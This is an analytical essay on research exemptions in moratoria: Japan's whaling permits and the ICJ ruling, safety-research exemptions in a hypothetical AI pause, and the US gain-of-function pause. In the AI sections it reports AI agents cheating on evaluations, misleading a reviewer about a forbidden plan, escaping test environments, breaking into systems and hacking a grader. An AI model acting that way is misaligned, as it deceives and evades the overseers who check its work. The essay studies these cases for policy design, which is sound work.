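The number of whales a study needs depends on how small a change it must detect, how precisely, and how soon. JARPA II aimed, among other things, to detect changes in the share of mature female minkes that were pregnant. Japan's researchers calculated that if this share started at 90% and fell at a rate of 1.5%, they would need 663 whales a year to detect the trend within six years, but only 87 a year to detect it within twelve years. To detect a decline within six years, they would need 348 whales a year if the rate were 2%, and 1,617 if it were 1%.

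Australia questioned Japan's choice of values for the formula, but not the formula itself. The research plan rarely explained those choices. Mangel testified that Japan could have obtained nearly the same accuracy with fewer whales, and Japan did not refute him. The Court noted that the choices for minkes consistently led to a sample of about 850. It thought the lack of explanation lent support to Australia's theory that Japan had started with the total and worked backwards.

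The figures for fin and humpback whales were harder to defend. Japan said it needed more minkes than before because JARPA II would model how the three species compete for food. But it planned to study minkes over six years and the other two species over twelve, with a review of the whole programme due after six. Japan calculated that it needed at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year to measure changes in the age of sexual maturity, but it set the target at 50 of each. Even Japan's expert witness, Walløe, called the fin whale proposal "not very well conceived". Most fin whales lived north of the research area, and the ships could haul aboard only the smaller ones, so the sample could not be random.

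### Targets and actual catches

Japan killed 853 minkes in JARPA II's first season, just above the annual target of 850. It fell short of the target in every later season the Court considered, killing 505 in the second season, 551 in the third, 170 in 2010–11 and 103 in 2012–13. Over all eight seasons, Japan killed about 3,600 minkes, or 53% of the 6,800 targeted.

The gap was far wider for the other species. The plan provided for killing ten fin whales in each of the first two seasons and 50 a year after that, or 270 over seven seasons. Japan killed 18, about 7%. The plan also provided for killing 250 humpbacks over the same period, starting in the third season, but Japan killed none.

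Japan blamed the shortfall in its catch on a fire aboard its factory ship and sabotage by the activist group Sea Shepherd. It had spared the humpbacks at the request of the IWC's chair. The judges accepted that sabotage might explain part of the shortfall in minkes, but pointed out that minke catches had dropped to 505 and 551 before the incidents Japan described. Australia attributed the shortfall to a fall in demand for whale meat.

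Japan's failure to change the plan was more damaging. It kept issuing permits for the full numbers and citing the three-species model, although it had almost no samples from two of the species. When pressed, it said that a longer or less precise study could still give useful results with fewer whales. But if about 450 minke whales a year were enough, the research did not require 850. Killing fewer whales than planned had therefore weakened Japan's legal position, which it could have avoided by lowering its target after the first few seasons.

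### Methods, results and cooperation

The Court did not object to lethal methods as such, since examining a whale's stomach contents or internal organs requires killing it, but it expected Japan to have considered whether biopsies, satellite tags and sightings could replace some of the killing. When a judge asked for such an analysis, Japan produced two documents. The first was a one-page summary of a 1997 disagreement within the Scientific Committee. The second, from 2007, dealt with JARPA rather than JARPA II, and included the remark that "lethal methods which could recover the cost for research" were more desirable.

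Other evidence suggested that money or meat had influenced the programme. Walløe said he had the impression that funding considerations had affected the sample sizes, though he saw nothing wrong with that. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the Antarctic programme was necessary "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat".

JARPA II had no end date. Japan argued that monitoring an ecosystem is a continuing task, but the Court thought a research programme should have had a time frame with intermediate targets. By 2014 Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from JARPA II. Neither was about the programme's objectives, and together they used data from nine whales. Japan's evidence of cooperation with other research institutions concerned the earlier programme, JARPA. Walløe said international cooperation would be difficult "for personal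 and political reasons", because scientists disagree about killing whales. That is a fair point about foreign institutes, but it does not explain why JARPA II cooperated so little with Japanese ones.

The Court ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had therefore breached the moratorium in every year it issued them. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits and to issue no more for JARPA II. It held that the zero limits cover all whaling except genuine research and aboriginal subsistence hunting, without deciding whether JARPA II was commercial whaling.

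The Court also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the research plan for review, even though the programme was unlawful. The duties to report and to consult gave other governments information but did not stop the whaling, which continued for nine years.

### The case for trusting the government

The four dissenting judges thought the Court should have given more weight to Japan's own judgment. According to the International Court of Justice's summaries of their opinions, Judge Owada argued that the convention leaves the design of research mainly to the government that grants the permit. He said courts should presume the government's good faith unless there is "hard conclusive evidence" against it. Judge Abraham would have intervened only if the sample sizes had been manifestly excessive, and he believed the majority had implicitly accused Japan of bad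 faith based on mere doubts. Judge Bennouna objected that the zero limits mention only commercial whaling, so the Court should have had to show that JARPA II was commercial. He thought it was not, because Japan did not run it for profit.

Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Yusuf*, found it "paradoxical" that a programme could be scientific research and yet not be for purposes of scientific research. He thought the Scientific Committee should assess research plans, and that its members could reasonably disagree about them. The committee had recommended using data from both JARPA and JARPA II in its own work on minke whales.

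A programme can produce real data and still kill more whales than the data require, and the surplus is then not for research. But Yusuf's reasoning raises a problem about the remedy. If some of the killing was justified, one might expect the Court to have objected only to the excess, but it struck down the permits as a whole.

The Court would have settled little by deferring to the Scientific Committee, because the committee could not refuse a permit and, in practice, could not agree on a position. Gales said that other members often dismissed criticism as political, which made many scientists reluctant to take sides. If the Court had also deferred to Japan, nobody outside the Japanese government could have stopped a badly designed programme unless it was obviously in bad faith.

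In *Separate opinion of Judge Xue*, Xue (2014) presumed that the activities were research and gave governments wide discretion, but still voted with the majority because Japan had not disproved the claim that its need for money determined the sample sizes. Xue reasoned that funding research by selling whale meat might have been acceptable before the moratorium, as long as stocks did not suffer, but that once other members had agreed to stop commercial whaling, excessive research catches undermined their joint effort. This argument requires less scientific judgment from a court than the majority's did, but it depends on evidence about funding, which a more careful government might not have left behind.

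### After the judgment

Japan obeyed the ruling, sending ships to the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season only for a survey that killed no whales. The case had not covered the North Pacific hunt, so that continued, with lower targets. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, lists 211 whales killed in that hunt in 2012, about twice as many as Japan killed in the Antarctic the following season.

In September 2014 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted its *Resolution on Whaling under Special Permit* (Resolution 2014-5). It turned the Court's reasoning into questions for the Scientific Committee, such as whether the sample sizes were reasonable and whether researchers could reach their objectives without killing whales. It also asked governments to issue no further permits until the committee had reviewed the programme and the IWC had considered the committee's report. The IWC by then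 met only every two years, so the request implied a wait until late 2016. Like other IWC resolutions, the resolution was not binding.

Japan promptly drew up a new Antarctic programme, NEWREP-A. According to the Institute of Cetacean Research, the Japanese body that carried out the hunts, it would last twelve years, with a review after six. Its objectives were to improve the data used to calculate minke catch limits and to build models of the Antarctic ecosystem. Japan had clearly designed the plan in response to the judgment, giving it an end date, a single target species and a yearly target of 333 minkes, less than half the old one.

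In early 2015, an expert panel reviewed the proposal on the Scientific Committee's behalf and found that the proposal had not shown a need to kill whales. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Whaling Affairs* lists the government's reply to the panel alongside the research plan. The fleet sailed that December and killed 333 minkes, more than three times as many as in 2012–13. The judgment had cut the number of whales Japan permitted itself to kill, but the catch was now higher than in some of the last seasons of the unlawful programme.

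Two months before the fleet sailed, Japan changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. Its new declaration excludes disputes about research on the living resources of the sea, or about their conservation, management or exploitation. Australia therefore could not bring a similar case against NEWREP-A. The Court had been the only body able to overrule a Japanese permit, and only because Japan had consented to its jurisdiction.

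In September 2018 the IWC voted down a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again. Japan announced in December that it would leave the convention, and its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. The next day its whalers resumed commercial hunting in Japanese waters. Outside the convention, Japan could no longer use Article VIII. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea also requires countries to work through the appropriate international organisations to conserve whales, which would have made a hunt on the high seas hard to defend. The Antarctic hunt ended with the 2018–19 season.

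In 2026 the zero limits are still in force and Japan is still outside the IWC. Japan hunts minke, Bryde's, sei and, since 2024, fin whales, under quotas it sets itself. Norway and Iceland are members, but the zero limits do not bind them.

### Did the exemption hollow out the moratorium?

Research was at first a minor gap in the moratorium. WWF's *Total Whales Killed in Whaling Operations Since the IWC Whaling Moratorium* (2010) counts 6,361 whales in the 1986–87 season. South Korea and Iceland killed 185 of them under special permits. Japan, the Soviet Union and Norway killed the other 97%, which was legal because they had objected to the moratorium.

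The Antarctic catch then fell sharply. The International Whaling Commission's *Total catches* records 1,941 minkes for Japan and 3,028 for the Soviet Union in 1985–86, a total of 4,969. The Soviet Union stopped after one more season, and JARPA began with a target of 300, about 6% of that total. The 853 minkes caught in 2005–06 were still only 17% of it.

Japan's own catches fell less sharply. Those 853 minkes equalled 44% of its last commercial catches in the Antarctic, and Japan still processed them on a factory ship for the same market. Across all its hunts, Japan killed 2,769 whales in 1986–87 and 912 in 2007–08, a fall of two-thirds.

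The moratorium accounts for only part of the decline. Judge Keith noted in a declaration attached to the judgment that the IWC had been tightening its limits for decades, and that by 1972 it allowed a catch of only 5,000 Antarctic minke whales a year. The moratorium never bound the Soviet Union to stop whaling, and Japanese demand for whale meat was shrinking.

How much harm the exemption did also depends on the moratorium's aim. If the aim was to let whale stocks recover, the harm was probably small. Even Australia did not claim that JARPA II would damage the stocks if it met its targets in full. If the aim was to end whaling for meat, the exemption defeated that aim in Japan's case for three decades. The convention supports both readings, since its preamble refers to both conserving whales and developing the whaling industry. "Hollowed out" fairly describes Japan's obligations, but not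 the moratorium as a whole.

### Was the exemption the price of Japan's consent?

Defenders of the exemption can argue that without it Japan would have kept its objection or left the IWC, and killed more whales. If Japan had continued to catch 1,941 Antarctic minkes a year, it would have killed about 62,000 by 2019. Under special permits it killed about 12,000. The difference overstates how many whales the exemption saved, since falling demand would have reduced commercial catches too, but the number could still have been large.

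The exemption in Article VIII was written decades before the moratorium and was not designed as a concession to Japan, which joined the convention only in 1951. In 1986, when the United States was threatening Japan's fishing fleet, the exemption made it easier for Japan to give way because its whalers could keep whaling. While Japan remained a member, it had to report its catches and submit its plans to other countries' scientists, and Australia could sue it for breaking the convention.

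The IWC has knowingly made a bargain of this sort at least once. Iceland left in 1992 and later asked to return with a reservation exempting it from the moratorium. Caddell explains that the members accepted this mainly because they preferred a whaling country inside the IWC to one that acted alone or strengthened a rival organisation.

Japan's departure from the International Whaling Commission in 2019 weakens the argument, though, because the exemption was still available and Japan was using it in two oceans when it left. Research permits had delayed the dispute over commercial whaling but hadn't settled it. Leaving also didn't lead to more killing. Japan had been taking about 640 whales a year under special permits, and its commercial quota for 2020 was 383.

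If Japan had left the IWC in 1986, the whales would probably have fared worse, because Japan had a bigger market for the meat then and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea was not yet in force. The exemption may therefore have been worth accepting in the early years but no longer by 2005, when Japan doubled its target. The other members had no way to narrow it as conditions changed, since they could not amend Article VIII by a vote. From 2007 to 2010 they tried to negotiate a compromise, including a draft deal that would have brought all whaling under IWC control with smaller catches. The talks collapsed in June 2010, three weeks after Australia had filed its case.

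## Safety-research exemptions in an AI pause

Many proposals to pause or slow frontier AI exempt safety research, much as the whaling convention exempts whaling for scientific research. The case for an exemption is stronger in AI. Whale stocks could have recovered without anyone studying them, but an AI pause is mostly meant to give safety researchers time, so it would achieve little if it stopped their work. The exemption is also easier to abuse in AI, because the same work often makes a model both safer and more useful.

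### Why safety research needs an exemption

When companies race, they spend less time at each level of AI capability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that researchers therefore make less safety progress at each level, and less in total by the time AI reaches any given level. Slowing down helps only if safety research continues in the meantime. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing for himself, adds that AI models could speed up this research by doing some of it.

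Amodei, who saw little point in a pause in 2023, argues that safety research needs capable models to study. He compares studying the alignment of the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. *The Checklist*, an essay on what a frontier laboratory must do to succeed at safety, makes staying close to the frontier a top priority, because a laboratory that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute.

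These arguments support exemptions of very different scope. Amodei's supports letting researchers run, examine and retrain the models that exist when a pause begins. The argument in *The Checklist* could justify training new and larger models, and a company that accepted it could describe almost any training run as preparation for safety research. Under the narrower exemption, however, researchers might correct the faults of existing models and find out only after the pause that their methods fail on stronger ones.

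Lifland and colleagues, who support pacing, would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring from their rule against using new models for AI research. They would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

### How far safety and capabilities research overlap

The best-known safety method that also made models more useful is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and further training rewards the first model for answers that score well. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the modern version in 2017 as a way to teach goals that are hard to write down. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a model trained this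 way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The new models also invented information about half as often. Later that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained by a similar method.

The training turned a model that was awkward to use into a popular product, and the product's success drew money into building larger models, even if the training mostly brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had. Training the largest version took less than 2% of the compute that GPT-3 had required, so a limit on the size of training runs would not have stopped it.

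*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether common safety tests measure anything other than general ability. The study combined each of 26 chat models' results on twelve capability tests into a single score, then checked whether models that ranked higher on this score also ranked higher on safety tests. A correlation of 100% would mean the two rankings were identical. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

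| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts; used in research on supervising stronger models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
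| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

A company could train a larger model, see its scores on the first four tests rise, and present this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Their results show that more capable models do better on tests of truthfulness, not that research on truthfulness makes models more capable. Someone deciding which projects to exempt should therefore not accept a higher test score as proof that a project is safety research. Sycophancy, however, grew worse as these models' capabilities improved, so ordinary progress would not have solved it.

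*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would use this kind of correlation to screen projects, paying only for those whose measured overlap with capabilities is below a threshold. This would be hard to apply to new work, because a project that has not started has no results to correlate. Ren and colleagues could calculate their correlations because dozens of models had already taken the tests.

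Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, studied safety methods rather than tests. They set agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and obeying disguised harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the model's scores and tried again. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model, and the researchers kept one test hidden to check whether the improvements were real.

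For all ten faults, the agents' top-scoring method improved the result on the hidden test. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further trials also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven faults for which 28 experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, because only they could revise their methods and because their result was the best of about 150 attempts.

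This is good evidence for a narrow exemption. The agents made measurable progress on small models with very little training compute, although they needed a frontier model to act as the researcher. In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The researcher in that trial did not have to be the strongest model available, but the stronger model had to be trained first.

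The study is less reassuring about side effects. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They had no reason to reject methods that raised those scores, since companies want models that are both safe and capable. A regulator enforcing a pause would also have to check for increases.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that AI agents might also speed up capabilities research more than safety research, because safety is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues similarly worry that some serious faults may appear only when a model works for days, so each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes.

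### What a draft AI treaty permits

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, does not rely on AI models to do the alignment research, for two reasons. First, early human-level AI may be unable to work out quickly how to align superintelligence, and more capable AI, which would have a better chance, would be more dangerous to build. Second, early human-level AI would have to be either aligned or controllable enough to do useful work despite being misaligned. Scher and colleagues doubt it would be either, and think confidence in either would be hard to justify. They accept that automating the research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

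The experiments by Chen and colleagues do little to answer these objections, because they deal with known faults that researchers can already measure. The experiments also bear on the second objection. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. In eight attempts, agents tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. The monitors caught these agents, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

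Article VIII of the draft, which restricts research, expressly permits work on applications such as drug discovery and climate modelling but has no exemption for safety research. A safety project is therefore legal only if it falls outside the restricted categories. Studying how an existing model reaches its answers would normally be legal. A training method that made general-purpose models both safer and much more capable would be restricted, because the drafters' notes apply the restriction to any research that advances AI capabilities. An international office would then decide whether to prohibit the method or allow it under monitoring.

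Article IV sets separate limits on training runs, measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval from both US and Chinese inspectors and may use only techniques on an official list. Larger runs are illegal, but the agreement's technical body may make exceptions for "safety evaluations" and other activities that its director considers safe. The United States and China could veto an exception through the agreement's Executive Council.

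The training runs in the study by Chen and colleagues would have been far too small to need approval. The 1,601 runs, at 30 minutes each on one chip, add up to about 800 chip-hours. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 similar chips would need about a week, or 2,800 chip-hours, to reach 10²² FLOP in a single run. The list of approved techniques could do more harm to safety research. Researchers could try a new alignment method on small models straight away, but they could not test it in a medium-sized run until officials added it to the list.

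### Research exclusions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which regulates AI rather than pausing it, has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI developed and used "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on any AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. The second exemption applies whatever the purpose of the work, so it also covers ordinary product development. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and other EU laws still apply.

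A company does not need a permit for either exclusion, whereas Japanese whalers had to apply to their own government for one. The company decides for itself whether its work qualifies, and a regulator can challenge that decision only afterwards.

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and broken into other computer systems. Amodei writes that the OpenAI agents also tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance. The Next Web reported in October that the European Commission had asked both companies how they test and contain their models, and that some lawyers thought the research exclusion exempted such testing from the Act. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

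The Act's wording supports arguments both for and against applying the exclusion. Article 2(8) describes testing a model before its release. An escape is hard to classify as testing in real-world conditions, because the Act defines this as testing a system "for its intended purpose" outside a laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave. But Article 55 requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce systemic risks that may stem from the "development" of those models, as well as from their sale and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the exclusion covered everything before release. The exclusion may also not apply if the agents ran on a model that the company was already selling.

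An agent that can break out of a test can harm outsiders before its developer releases anything. The drafters treated a model's release as the point at which the public needs protection, which makes sense for a product that is harmless until someone uses it. A safety-research exemption in a pause would need to address the risk of escape during testing, for instance by covering only experiments that meet a containment standard.

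### A request to train a large model for safety research

Suppose a pause forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a company requests an exemption for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the limit, to study whether larger models deceive their testers more often. The regulator could ask, as the International Court of Justice did about Japan's whaling, whether the project's design is reasonable in relation to its stated objectives.

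The company should have to justify the size of the run separately. One very large model would add a single point to a trend. For about 1.5% of the compute in a 10²⁶ FLOP run, the company could instead train five models from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, each using about three times as much compute as the last. If it replied that some kinds of deception might appear only in larger models, it would still have to explain why it needed 10²⁶ FLOP rather than 10²⁵, just as Japan had to explain why it needed 850 whales. The regulator should be suspicious if the proposed model is the same size as the company's next commercial one. It should also compare the compute the company uses with the amount it requested, and reduce later permits if the research needed less.

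The company should also show that it has considered alternatives to training a new model, and explain what they cannot reveal. Ren and colleagues found their correlation between capabilities and sycophancy by testing existing models. Researchers can also retrain an existing model to deceive people and then study how to detect the deception.

A permit should have an end date and a list of experiments, with a review partway through. Once the experiments end, the company would delete the model or hand it to a custodian. It would publish its results, including any failure to find deception, and the body that issues permits would consider its publication record before granting another. Outside researchers should be able to use the model on the same terms as the company's staff and propose their own experiments. If the company refused them access, its claim that it needed the model for research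 would be less believable.

On these facts, the permitting body should refuse the large run and approve the series of smaller ones. If deception rose steeply among the largest models in the series, the company would have a better case for training a somewhat larger one.

A safety-research exemption for AI needs stricter rules than the one for whaling, for two reasons. The Court ruled after Japan's programme had been running for nine years, but a training run may last only months, so whoever grants the permit must decide before the run starts. A trained model also remains useful after the research ends, and the company can copy it, sell it or use it to build other models.

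A more serious limitation of the Court's questions in AI is that they can identify a project that is larger than its research requires, but not a sound project that also advances capabilities. The 2022 work on human feedback would probably have passed on every point, since it used little compute and OpenAI published the method. To stop such work, a rule must depend on the work's effects as well as its purpose. Dean and Larsen would count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, even if the project also improves safety. Under their rule, a company could still have developed the method, but only within its compute allowance for capabilities.

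### How mislabelled work shortens the delay

A company's exempt compute may advance capabilities, either because the company mislabels capabilities work as safety research or because safety research done in good faith also improves capabilities. Gan's economic model can be used to estimate how much this would speed up progress. In the model, a company's total compute doubles every six months, and its speed of progress is proportional to the square root of the compute it spends on capabilities research. A company that spends half of its compute on capabilities takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. If it spends a quarter instead, it takes 4.1 months longer.

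Now suppose the company follows the allocation that Lifland and colleagues suggest, with 70% of compute for customers, 25% for safety and 5% for capabilities. If a fraction *f* of the safety compute really advances capabilities, the speed relative to an unrestricted company at the same date and capability level is

*m* = √((5 + 25*f*) / 50),

and the number of months to the end point is

*T* = 12 log₂(1 + 1.83/*m*).

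| Safety compute that advances capabilities | Real capabilities share | Relative speed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 32% | 15.1 months |
| 10% | 7.5% | 39% | 12.2 months |
| 20% | 10% | 45% | 10.2 months |
| 40% | 15% | 55% | 7.4 months |
| All | 30% | 77% | 3.0 months |

If a fifth of the safety compute advances capabilities, the company loses about a third of the delay. A fifth is realistic, since Lifland and colleagues assume in their own forecasts that safety work advances capabilities as much as another five percentage points of capabilities compute would.

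Mislabelling matters less under a looser cap. If capabilities research officially received 20% of compute, mislabelling the same five points would shorten the delay only from 5.5 to 4.1 months. A government that wants a severe slowdown therefore needs much more accurate labelling than one that wants a mild slowdown.

The calculation treats mislabelled compute as fully productive. A company that had to disguise its experiments would probably get less out of them, so the table may overstate the effect of deliberate cheating. The square-root relationship is also Gan's assumption, and a stronger response to compute would change every row.

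### Designs and their costs

An independent permit body would correct the most obvious flaw in the whaling exemption, which let each government approve its own whalers' research. The main drawback is delay. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues tried about 150 methods for each fault within days, and nobody could review each one before it ran. Permits would therefore have to cover whole programmes, with individual approval only for large training runs. The body would also need experts, many of whom work for the companies that would apply. If rival governments held a veto, as in the draft by Scher and colleagues, one of them could block a good project or learn its secrets from the application.

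A quota limits the damage when reviewers make mistakes. Lifland and colleagues would start with a safety allocation of about 5% of compute, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to 25% once the rules worked. They propose these figures as minimums for safety research, but an exemption would use them as maximums. A 5% quota might not slow safety research much at first. Gan cites figures showing that in one week of 2026 Anthropic used about 6% of its research compute, and so a smaller share of its total compute, on safety. Gan also assumes that doubling safety compute from 5% to 10% speeds up safety learning by only about a fifth. The quota would mainly rule out projects that need a lot of compute, such as long experiments with agents that work for days. Because it limits only the amount of compute, it would not stop a method that greatly improves capabilities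 but needs little compute.

Companies could also register their research plans before they start. Chen and colleagues required this of their agents on a large scale. Before each run, the agent wrote a short paper describing its method. Nobody could change the paper once the results arrived, and a monitor rejected any code that differed materially from the description. Registration lets others compare what a company planned with what it did, and it takes little effort when AI writes and checks the paperwork. It suits exploratory research less well, because researchers often don't know what they are looking for. It also reveals ideas if rivals can read the register. Registration cannot stop a bad project unless someone has the power to refuse the project, as Japan's whaling plans showed.

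Lifland and colleagues propose that a company publish the results of all work done with its safety compute, and nearly all the code. This would reduce the incentive to use that compute for capabilities research, because the company would pay for the research alone but share the benefits with its competitors. They admit that companies might then keep their best production code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, which would make the research less relevant to the models people use. They would allow some approved redactions, with auditors ensuring that any advance in capabilities was still published. Publication could also help developers in countries outside the pause, and some safety findings, such as new ways to make a model assist with an attack, are dangerous to publish in full.

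The remaining option is to bar companies from selling a model trained under the exemption, much as a ban on selling whale meat would have removed Japan's financial reason to catch more whales than its research needed. A ban on sales alone would be too weak, because a company may gain more by using the model in its own research. The ban would also have to cover using the model internally for capabilities work and training other models on the model's outputs. It could not easily cover what the staff had learned. The company might also keep the model until the pause ended and then release it, so the ban should continue after the pause until competitors have had time to train something similar.

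A ban on sales would make safety research more expensive, since no revenue would offset the cost of a large run. Smaller companies and universities would need public money. Researchers also could not observe how a model behaves with millions of users. One assumption in Gan's model is that half of safety learning happens without dedicated compute, for example through the study of models already in use.

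For research on existing models, registration and a quota are probably enough, because these projects can be numerous, quick and cheap. New training runs above the pause's limit should require an independent permit, and the resulting models should not be sold or used internally. Both kinds of research should be published by default, with an auditor deciding what to withhold. Under these rules, researchers would find it hardest to study faults that appear only in models larger than any that existed when the pause began. If Scher and colleagues are right that the hardest alignment problems will appear only at advanced levels of capability, this is a serious loss, and whoever issues the permits would eventually have to weigh it against the danger of training such a model.

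## Gain-of-function research: a pause that depended on a definition

Between October 2014 and December 2017, the US government paused new funding for some experiments on influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases MERS and SARS. Officials exempted up to half of the projects they had stopped. But the longest dispute has been over work in Wuhan, China, that needed no exemption because officials had decided the pause did not cover it.

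Gain-of-function research can give an organism any new property, and most of it threatens nobody, so a rule has to define which research is dangerous. The government did this in 2014 and rewrote the definition in 2017, 2024, 2025 and 2026.

### The ferret experiments and the 2012 halt

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely spread between people. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

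According to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2022), critics worried about the security risks of publishing the results and about an accidental release. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, at first asked the journals to leave out the details. It changed its mind in March 2012, and both papers had appeared by June.

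In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to work that made H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They would keep testing strains that emerged in nature. The halt lasted a year. When the researchers ended it, they said that colleagues in the United States, or with US funding, should wait until the US government had set its conditions. A month later, the US health department published criteria for funding such work.

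The researchers had little trouble defining what to stop, because their pause covered one virus and one property, and few laboratories did the work. The government attempted a broader pause in 2014.

### What the 2014 pause covered

The immediate cause was a series of laboratory accidents unrelated to gain-of-function research. The US Government Accountability Office's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) describes two of them. In June 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead. In July, researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a government cold room.

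The U.S. government (2014) announced on 17 October that it would release no new money for projects "reasonably anticipated to confer attributes to influenza, MERS, or SARS viruses" that would make them more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. The pause would last until the government adopted a new policy on gain-of-function research. Officials expected this to take less than a year, but it took more than three.

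The pause covered only three viruses, so it did not affect work on Ebola, for example. Officials had chosen the three because they spread easily through the air and could cause pandemics. Researchers could still test viruses found in nature, including for flu surveillance, unless they expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous. The pause also did not cover computer modelling or work on single genes that produced no infectious virus.

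Privately funded researchers could legally continue the same experiments, although the government encouraged them to stop. The government halted affected work under federal contracts, but the pause was voluntary for researchers who already had federal grants (U.S. government, 2014).

The words "reasonably anticipated" made the pause depend on a forecast, but nobody had specified how likely a dangerous result had to be. NIH wrote to the scientists in charge of the projects it had identified and asked them to assess whether the pause applied to their own experiments. The agency that funded the work then decided unclear cases one by one.

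A high threshold can let through substantial risk. Suppose officials read "reasonably anticipated" as "more likely than not", and ten laboratories each plan an experiment with a 20% chance of producing a more dangerous virus. None of the experiments meets the definition, but if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one produces such a virus is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A definition of restricted AI research that relied on expected results would have the same weakness.

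### How many projects the pause stopped

Published figures differ on how many projects the pause affected and how many received exemptions. The Congressional Research Service counts 18 projects and contracts, seven of which were later exempted. GAO counts 21 affected projects. Francis Collins, then NIH's director, also gave a total of 21 when the pause ended in December 2017, and said NIH had made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS.

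The count of seven exemptions among 18 projects is probably an early one, and the count of ten among 21 is probably the final one. NIH first listed 18 projects in October 2014, and the government warned a month later that the number might change as NIH discussed the details with researchers. NIH exempted fewer than half of the projects on either count (39% or 48%), though it had only asked the holders of some of the unexempted grants to stop.

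The head of the funding agency could grant an exemption only by determining in writing that the research was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". As with whaling permits, the body granting the exemption had an interest in the work, because it had already chosen to fund it. But the test was much stricter than the whaling test, "for purposes of scientific research", so it is surprising that nearly half of the projects passed.

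MERS was killing about a third of the people known to have it, and there was no vaccine. Researchers on the MERS projects wanted laboratory mice that would fall ill with the disease so that they could test treatments. A virus that became more harmful to mice met the definition because it was more harmful "in mammals", even if it was no more dangerous to people. In such cases the exemption corrected a definition that was too broad, so the number of exemptions alone does not show that officials undermined the pause.

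### A review that saw three projects

In January 2017 the White House told departments how to set up a permanent review of gain-of-function research. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, published its version in December, which ended the pause for the research it funded. People usually call the framework P3CO, short for Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight. By 2022 HHS appeared to be the only department that had created such a review.

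P3CO applied to any pathogen, not just three viruses, but covered only research "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen had to be likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. Under the 2014 pause, it had been enough for a virus to become either more harmful or more transmissible in a mammal. The MERS work in mice would often have fallen outside the new definition. HHS also excluded natural pathogens, surveillance, and vaccine development, including the production of fast-growing virus strains for vaccines.

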